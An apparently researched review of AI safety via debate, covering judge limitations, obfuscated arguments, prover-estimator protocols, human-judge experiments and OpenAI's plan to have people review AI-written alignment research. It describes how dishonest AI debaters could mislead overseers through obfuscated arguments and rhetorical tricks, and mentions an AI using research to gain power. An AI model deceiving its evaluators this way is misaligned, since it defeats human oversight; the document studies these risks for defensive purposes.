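This works when the judge can tell from the argument's form alone whether the step is valid. It fails if a term changes meaning between two statements, which a judge who doesn't know the term is unlikely to notice. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the opponent doesn't point out. They add that people often reason with concepts they cannot formalize, so the judge has no form to check.

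Some disputes end in a fact that the judge can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument about a large change to a program. The argument narrows to a single function, then to a library the function relies on, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. But disputes are not guaranteed to end this way. A dispute about whether a hospital's dosing program is safe enough might end with a side effect that one debater calls acceptable and the other does not.

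The debate may also be too long for the judge to understand as a whole. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory she can still judge it, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. Irving and colleagues concede that people may judge less reliably this way.

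Even a judge who reasons perfectly can have trouble if her patience is limited. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a judge who updates her beliefs correctly on everything she hears but can process only a fixed number of facts. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the honest debater can reveal them all. With fewer turns, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the question is whether an even number of 100 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who has seen 99 of them knows no more about the answer than one who has seen none.

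The judge also has to accept, against ordinary habits of argument, that refuting one of a debater's points is enough to defeat the whole case. If Bob makes a moving point and a duller one, and Alice shows that the duller one is misleading, the judge should award Alice the win even though the moving point still stands. Without this rule, the debaters would have to cover every branch of the argument and the debate would no longer be short. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered, and they expect that judges may need explicit instructions. When a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, the rule needs to be adjusted so that debaters state how confident they are in each piece and an opponent can attack a piece only for overconfidence.

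The judge should also reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled, provided the debater can justify this. If she accepts such admissions too easily, debaters will make them all the time, which developers would notice. If she accepts too few, debaters will confidently answer questions they can't resolve. Developers may not notice that, because they would have to know which questions those were.

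Last, the judge has to follow the argument even when its conclusion contradicts what she already believes. Psychologists call failing to do this belief bias. Debate is especially vulnerable to it because each debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Neither debater will then defend that premise unless one of them has noticed her doubt.

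### Whether people are above the threshold

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that judges need to reach only "some threshold of judge performance", above which the AI systems' own capacity would be practically the only limit on what debate can do. Debate's main competence assumption is that people are above this threshold. Irving and colleagues don't justify this assumption. They call it an empirical question, explain why it might be false and leave it to experiments with human judges, which other researchers later ran.

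They also suggest remedies in case people fall short, beginning with a majority vote among several judges. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 84%. But if they share a bias so completely that they always reach the same verdict, voting leaves accuracy at 70%.

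Real judges probably fall in between. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other third, where a common belief misleads them. Each judge still averages 70%. A majority vote of five judges corrects nearly all the random errors on the first group, raising accuracy to about 99%, but makes the shared errors on the second group more frequent, lowering accuracy to 16%. Overall accuracy is then 72%.

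Debaters trained to win will also learn to appeal to any common belief that makes judges easy to mislead, as the liar did with the digit 8. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence judges' belief bias. This would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

Their other suggestions include training judges, giving them better instructions, using debate only on questions that people judge well, and giving more weight to better judges. For the last of these, developers would need a way to identify the better judges. One proposal is to compare each judge with the majority, but this would mark down a judge who didn't share the majority's bias. Independent tests avoid that problem if they cover the beliefs that matter.

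Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates. They propose to check the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates, which would show whether it copies people accurately, including the mistakes that people share.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is good enough. In the prime example, Bob had to know which half of the range Alice had miscounted. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always knows, but a real Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where.

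Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with human judges and debaters (*Debate update*, 2020). They had fixed other weaknesses of the game. For example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the argument has gone since, a rule designed to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few false steps, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which steps are false.

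Their simplest illustration uses a very large number, RSA-2048. The honest debater relies on a quick mathematical test that can show a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range he chose again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a range with no factor in it. The judge will check that range and correctly find that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

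Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, because judges could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more troubled that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer every physics question in their tests with an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one. To do this, the debater makes many relevant sub-claims, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The debater is better off not knowing which sub-claims are false.

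An obfuscated argument is hard for the judge to tell from a sound one because almost all of its steps are correct. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If she also misjudges one step in a hundred, then checking 100 steps of a sound argument will lead her to reject at least one of them about 63% of the time. She would need to be far more accurate than 99% to learn much from such a search. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

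A more competent judge would help with the final claims but would not solve the main problem, because nobody can point her to the false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, either because the arguments are short or because their conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

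A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system could check is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she chose, and human judgment decides the last round.

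Suppose Alice says that the dosing program is safe because of 100 smaller claims, all of which must be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each claim a 99% chance of being true and Alice's conclusion a 0% chance. To earn a large reward, Alice would have to find a claim whose probability is badly wrong. She can't do that without knowing which claim is false, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice on average, using not much more computing power than she does.

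But Bob could say the same about an honest argument whose 100 claims were all true. Each of his probabilities would be off by only one percentage point, so Alice could win very little by correcting him. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of differing from what Alice says. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that her conclusion changes is then at most ρ × ε. When a conclusion needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each claim could overturn it. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

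The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail. But the protocol could reject many correct arguments, because mathematical proofs typically depend on every step and are therefore unstable. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use the new protocol for other claims.

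*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers are correct and support her, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob can pick one at random and catch a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If she names only 50, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check them all. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too fragile. To do that, he needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which parts are false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the 2025 protocol's holds only on average.

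### What the newer protocols leave to the judge

Both protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. At the last level, the oracle's answer is correct by definition. The proofs therefore guarantee that a debate's result follows from what people would say about the final claims, but not that people would be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they leave open.

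The judge's random errors matter too. If an argument has five levels, like the one with 66 papers, Li and colleagues' protocol guarantees that a lying Alice loses at least one run in 1,024, because Bob has to pick a false claim five times in a row. A judge who wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims would make an honest Alice lose about ten runs in 1,024. The one extra loss from lying would be hard to detect among these errors, so developers would need far more runs than the theory suggests, or a judge who almost never errs.

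The judge also has to approve the rule that connects the smaller claims to the larger one. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this rule, and they assume that everyone agrees on it before the debate starts. In their example, the rule is that a majority of correct papers settles the question. But if 40 of the papers analyzed the same survey, each might be correct while together they provided much less evidence than 40 separate studies. Bob could keep picking papers at random without finding a false claim. Someone has to notice that the papers should not have counted as separate votes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this problem of correlated evidence as unsolved for debate.

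## What experiments with human judges found about debate

Researchers have tested debate with several hundred human judges, usually by asking them questions about a story that only the debaters have read. Each debater defends one of two answers and may show the judge short passages from the text. The judge depends on the debaters for the rest of the story, much as an evaluator would depend on AI systems that know more than she does.

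Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question comes with a correct answer, so researchers can measure how often judges are right. General knowledge hardly helps the judges because the plots are fictional.

### Early debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers and to support each argument with one to three excerpts. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story themselves. On the largest group of questions, the excerpts raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%). Majority votes among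 the three workers who judged each question ranked the three conditions in the same order.

The writers had argued independently, without rebutting each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 best and allowed them up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. Judges who had only the story and excerpts chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when judges also saw the arguments and 72.2% when they saw the counter-arguments too. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

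The two-turn experiment also gives some evidence about whether judges recognize when they can't answer a question. Judges could abstain, but at first they did so on only about 8% of questions, and some explained in a survey that they did not like to appear indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. On first judgments without arguments, wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%, but correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%. The judges gave up more than three correct answers for each wrong one they avoided, so they could only weakly tell which of their answers were wrong.

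### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. The researchers hid the whole story from the judge and recruited better debaters. The 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could include quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge questioned both sides and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

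Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one answer. They assigned that answer at random, so the consultant was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce so large a gap about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). That calculation treats the sessions as independent, but the same few people judged all of them. The researchers also introduced consultancy only months after the debates had begun. The p-value therefore overstates the strength of the evidence, although the researchers ran additional checks to support the result.

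Judges got roughly 25 debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's false intuition. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too early for either debater to answer her final reasoning. Some debates had several of these faults. Accuracy also varied widely between judges, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

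When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate showed no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the human experts had, and it was less persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with each other and explaining their verdicts well. The judges gave 953 verdicts in the test phase. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only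 the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001). Asking questions did not make judges more accurate.

These judges were also better at recognizing when they were wrong than the 2022 judges who could abstain. When the researchers excluded every transcript verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

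The title's claim about persuasive models rests on a different part of the study, where the judges were language models. More persuasive debaters made those judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges did not face a similar range of debaters, so the study does not show that more persuasive debaters would also make people more accurate.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, whereas a developer's model may be right far more often. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the full stories answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Most of those questions were different from the ones the human judges saw, but the figure suggests that accepting the model's answer might have worked better than judging debates. Accepting the answer would be little use if the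 model might lie, which is the case debate is for. Still, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy doesn't mean it would have the same lead over simply accepting the model's answer.

### Missing information and missing ability

A judge who has not read a story lacks information but is able to understand it. Readers with unlimited time answer at least 89% of these questions correctly. When a debater shows her the sentence that answers the question, she knows what it means and can usually see why it matters. The pharmacist who must approve a dosing program may not be able to understand the evidence she is shown. A debater can show her the faulty line of code, and software can confirm that the line is in the program, but if she can't read code, she still won't know whether the line is faulty.

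Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge this limit. Khan et al. add that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which their answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Some disputes have similar agreed facts, such as a software version number, but stronger models may also rely on knowledge they can't trace to a source a judge could check.

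The design also helps the honest debater, who can reread a short text until he finds the passage that refutes his opponent. The reading experiments therefore don't test the obfuscated arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano, in which the honest debater could not find the false steps. They are good evidence that debate can save a judge time on material she could have understood alone, but weak evidence that it helps with material she could not have.

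### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges who know nothing about a story also have no beliefs about it. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Other evaluators may start out sure of something false, such as that antibiotics cure flu.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they chose 68 judges, half who accepted the scientific consensus and half who were skeptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, first alone and then after three rounds with AI advisers that could cite sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, in which judges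 heard from a single adviser.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both judges with mainstream views and skeptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to about 56% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics, so the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for skeptics. In the mainstream group, 22.9% of consultancies turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

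The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected it. After a debate in which one side argued for the truth and had sources to cite, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, half of those given with moderate confidence, and a third of those given with strong confidence. This is roughly what belief bias would predict, though people may also have been most confident about the claims that were hardest to correct.

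In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model tried to persuade people of true or false claims without the opponent it would face in a debate. When people had little confidence in their own answers, the model was equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth, and 45% of participants' answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If these results carry over to evaluators, true claims have no built-in advantage on questions evaluators are unsure about, and the opponent's rebuttals would have to create one.

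Evaluators may also have beliefs about the model itself. Judges in the debate experiments do not know which answer the model would have given without an assigned side, but evaluators at work will often know or guess. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a model that they knew was usually right (it was right on 75% of the questions). Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate without rebuttals. This helped only on questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

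### Four rhetorical strategies in detective stories

A debater trained to win would look for weaknesses like these. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric alone could move human judges. They used four detective stories with published solutions, so they knew the culprit in each. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Both models had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judge had not read.

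The researchers generated an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four strategies and left the other side's words unchanged. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, which let the researchers separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

| Strategy | What the debater did | Shift toward that side |
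|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Organized later arguments around the facts in its opening account | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Repeatedly used a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical-sounding terms that added no evidence | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words and one additional supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the strategies, and 49.7% when the other side did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average benefit of using a strategy. None of the four strategies had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the data do not show that any works better than the others.

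Several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six language models changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it. The opponent's words stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to the jargon. The verbose side had an extra reason to offer, which a sensible judge might count in its favor. On the other hand, the researchers told the models which strategies to use, and a system trained over many debates to win human verdicts might find more effective ones.

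The judges also did barely better than chance, with only about 51% choosing the real culprit, with or without the rhetoric. Whether rhetoric would give dishonest debaters the advantage in other debates depends on how often the honest debater would otherwise win. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, using a rhetorical strategy multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. Suppose the same were true elsewhere and only the dishonest debater used one. An honest debater who would otherwise win 84% of the time, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, would then win about 78%, and training would still reward honesty. But one who would otherwise win 55% of the time would win only about 46%, and training would begin to reward lying.

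An effect of this size is therefore most dangerous where judges are already close to guessing. It also threatens protocols in which a person reads a whole exchange and decides who seems right, as these participants did, more than it threatens the original proposal, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one step. Jargon won't do much to help a debater defend the claim that 81 is prime, but it could help if the last step is a matter of judgment, such as whether a drug's side effect is acceptable.

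Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story used only one order, and the accuser spoke first in the two stories that judges found easier. With only four stories, the experiment can't separate the advantage of speaking first from differences between the stories.

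Few judges noticed the manipulation. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, but 49% also reported it in the ordinary ones. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. The judges who identified it chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Judges who said they had experience judging debates were no more accurate than the rest, nor were those who felt most confident.

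Judges of one story, about a stolen necklace, seemed to do better when they attended to physical evidence. Marks from high heels in the carpet pointed to the thief, while the innocent colonel wore a suit with suspiciously large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counter-arguments, as researchers have proposed for judges in court. They also did not let participants deliberate as a jury. The vote among three crowdworkers in 2022 was the closest these debate experiments came to a jury, and it did not make the arguments useful.

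### Whether anyone measured unaided competence

Together, these studies test whether people can choose between two answers using evidence they can read, change their minds when they are wrong, ignore style and recognize their own uncertainty. None separately tests whether people can check a single disputed step, which the 2018 argument depends on. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges assessed full transcripts. The judges in these studies also didn't have to approve the rule by which smaller claims support a larger one.

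Rahman and colleagues measured the same judges on the same claims before and after a debate. The seven-point gain shows that help improved their judgment, but the debaters provided sources as well as arguments. The judges might have gained as much from reading the sources alone, as the crowdworkers did from excerpts in 2022. Recchia and colleagues also recorded each participant's answers before and after help, though without a full debate. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their opinion at the start, but the judges hadn't seen the story and could only guess, so their first answers reflect a lack of information rather than their competence.

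The 2022 crowdworkers rotated through all three conditions with different questions, so each worker's performance can be compared across conditions. Those who did better with the story alone also tended to do better with excerpts and arguments (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match), so the help did not make up for differences in the workers' own skill.

None of these studies directly tested debate's competence assumption. To do so, researchers could give a judge the final disputed claim from a finished debate, without the debaters' arguments, and compare her verdict with an expert's. Repeating this in subjects progressively further from what she knows would show where her unaided competence ends. Without such a test, a developer can't tell from the studies' accuracy figures whether a judge will be competent to decide the last step of a debate about work she doesn't understand.

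## OpenAI's plan for people to review alignment research written by AI

In 2022 OpenAI proposed that AI systems write most of the research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. Human researchers would spend their time reviewing this work with AI help. In the debate experiments, judges chose between two answers and the researchers knew which one was right, but alignment research has no known right answer to check the reviewers' judgments against. Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, wrote or co-wrote the three main texts.

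### From doing research to reviewing it

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) starts from training on human feedback, which works only if people can accurately evaluate what a model does. OpenAI expected that people would no longer be able to do this as models took on harder work, where evaluation might mean finding every flaw in a codebase or scientific paper. It therefore planned to train models to help people evaluate, mainly through recursive reward modeling. It already had some evidence that such help works, including a critic model that helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

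OpenAI also planned to train models to do alignment research. It thought a method that would keep working however capable AI became was probably very hard to find. It aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and then look for better methods. Leike had called such a system a minimal viable product for alignment in a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

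Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, writes that an AI system that writes alignment research would not need an internet connection, long-term memory, goals of its own or much knowledge of biology or physics. It could even fail to mention flaws it knew about, as long as reviewers had some other way to find them.

OpenAI's August 2022 plan depends on the company's belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. In 2018 Leike and colleagues had claimed that evaluation is easier than production for many tasks, without singling out alignment research. OpenAI gave no argument for its belief in the plan, but Leike gave one in an essay in December 2022.

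### Starting with a human-level researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The announcement says that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

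This doesn't contradict the 2022 belief, which was only that judging research is easier than doing it. Judging research could be the easier task and still be too hard for the people who have to do it, like checking the dosing program in one afternoon. In a talk that February, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) explained that as AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

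OpenAI therefore aimed first for an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, whose work people might still be able to judge. In Filan's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said this system would work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, rather than starting with superintelligence, and that version would then do the same for the next. He hoped to know within two years which techniques could align the first automated researcher, and to have it mostly finished within three.

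The plan uses the same induction as recursive reward modeling, with the human-level AI researcher as the first case. If human reviewers approve a flawed method from that researcher, developers will use it to build the next system, whose research will be harder for the reviewers to judge. Leike acknowledges that alignment research written by AI needs especially close scrutiny, because an AI system could use it to gain power over people.

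"Roughly human-level" is also a loose description. Leike told Filan that language models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that a system which merely knows more facts than people is not particularly frightening. Its work may still be harder to review, because reviewers would lose the advantage of knowing things the model does not.

Besides human review, OpenAI wanted automated searches for bad behavior and for warning signs in a model's internal workings. To test these methods, it would train misaligned models on purpose and check whether the methods detected them.

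The 2023 plan also gave a larger role to generalization, or how training on some tasks affects a model's behavior on others. In 2022 Leike wanted to rely on it as little as possible, because developers who stop evaluating a system can't tell when its good behavior stops carrying over. By 2023 his team was studying whether a model trained on easy tasks, which people can judge, would do well on hard ones. If it did, evaluators would need to be competent only at the easy tasks, but someone would still have to establish that the training had carried over to tasks where nobody could check the answers. Leike suggested training one model this way and another through scalable oversight, then having each check the other's answers.

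### What the reviewer still has to know

In his 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks by how much help a person needs to evaluate them. At level one, she can judge the work alone. At level two, she needs an assistant whose tasks are all level one, so she can check everything it tells her. For example, she might never find a bug in a large program, but she can confirm it once the assistant shows her the line and an input that makes the program fail. At level three, she needs an assistant whose work she can judge only with help.

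Leike thought that level two would already be very useful, because it would give developers alignment research without any flaw that a person could confirm once someone pointed it out. At this level, the reviewer's main unaided task is to judge whether the flaws pointed out to her are real. She must also know which level she is on, because at higher levels she can no longer check the assistant directly. Leike called knowing the level a core unsolved problem and warned that an AI system might know better than its supervisors which tasks they can evaluate.

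Leike told Filan that evaluators need some knowledge of the subject to adjudicate. He based this on preliminary experiments in which people who could not code used AI help to look for problems in code and did not know what to ask. Reviewers of alignment research therefore probably need to be alignment researchers themselves. Leike pointed out that there are few of them, their time is expensive, and they disagree about a great deal. In a post on X, Leike (2026) added that evaluating most alignment research takes "research taste."

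The amount of research to review is a further difficulty. Leike estimated that a machine-learning paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, counting four reviewers at three hours each. At that rate, one full-time reviewer could keep up with about 83 automated researchers working at human speed. Leike expected to run automated researchers equivalent to millions of people. Reviewing the work of even one million would take 12,000 full-time reviewers, while the Superalignment team had about 20 members and little chance of growing past 100.

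Leike agreed that people could not look at everything, so he proposed giving every piece of work some chance of being checked by a person, which would show how often the work is bad. These checks would not catch a rare but serious flaw in a paper that nobody checked. AI systems would have to do nearly all the reviewing, and people's main job would be to decide how far to trust them.

People would also have to judge the research as a whole. OpenAI's announcement says that solving the problem includes convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it has been solved. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that people can combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion, so judging the research as a whole is a separate skill from judging papers one at a time.

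### Proofs, games, phones and employees

Leike's essay gives examples from five areas to support the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He says the examples don't prove that the principle holds for alignment research, but he thinks they strongly suggest it does.

His formal examples, which include the 2018 P-versus-NP argument and the search for mathematical proofs, apply fully to one kind of alignment research: proving theorems in a formal language. A simple program can check such a proof, however clever the AI system that wrote it. The program can't determine whether anything useful about a real AI system follows from the theorem, so a person must still judge that.

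Leike also argues that any game worth watching must be hard to play well but easy to judge, or the audience could not tell who was winning. Spectators can tell because the game has scoring rules, but they may be much worse at judging a single move before the game is over. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its methods must handle solutions as creative as move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. People could use the match's final score to judge that move, but reviewers have no such score when they must decide whether to use a new alignment method.

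Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one, because any buyer can hold them and see how long the batteries last. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers can't measure what is in the pills without a laboratory, and many supplements don't do what their makers claim. Alignment research seems closer to supplements, because its most serious failures might appear only after developers have used it in a system too capable for them to correct.

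Employers, too, spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if employers couldn't judge work this way, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that bothered with them would lose out to companies that didn't. This is a reasonable argument that managers' judgments are better than chance, though he doesn't claim that they are accurate. But a company can profit from judgments only slightly better than chance, because it makes many of them and can survive most mistakes. A developer deciding whether a method will keep a powerful system under control may need to be right about that one method.

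### How often two committees agreed

Leike's closest comparison is with academic research. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested how consistently its reviewers choose papers by sending 882 submissions to two committees that didn't know about each other. Leike reports that the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers and 94% of decisions about which papers to select for talks. He calls this level of agreement remarkably high for so little reviewing time.

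Two committees that paid no attention to the papers would also agree much of the time, because both would reject most of them. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have agreed with probability

0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 0.649.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree:

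κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.35

The committees therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. This is a slight overestimate, because the 77% includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews.

| Decision | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
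|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, all 882 papers | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.35 |
| The same, without withdrawn papers | 73.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |
| Choose for a talk | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |

The choice of papers for talks is a better test of whether reviewers recognize excellent work, and the two committees did barely better than chance. One chose 29 papers and the other 25, but only three were on both lists, compared with about one if they had chosen at random. The committees agreed on more than 94% of papers because both chose almost none of them for talks.

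Leike compares the NeurIPS figures favorably with those of OpenAI's paid labelers, who agreed with each other 70 to 80% of the time. But if the labelers were choosing between two answers that were equally likely to win, they would agree only 50% of the time by chance. Their kappa would then be 0.4 to 0.6, higher than the committees'.

Still, the result supports Leike's more modest claim that 12 hours of reviewing gives some real information about 1,000 hours of work. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded papers the committee had marked as close calls, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. But one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later analysis, suggests that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary.

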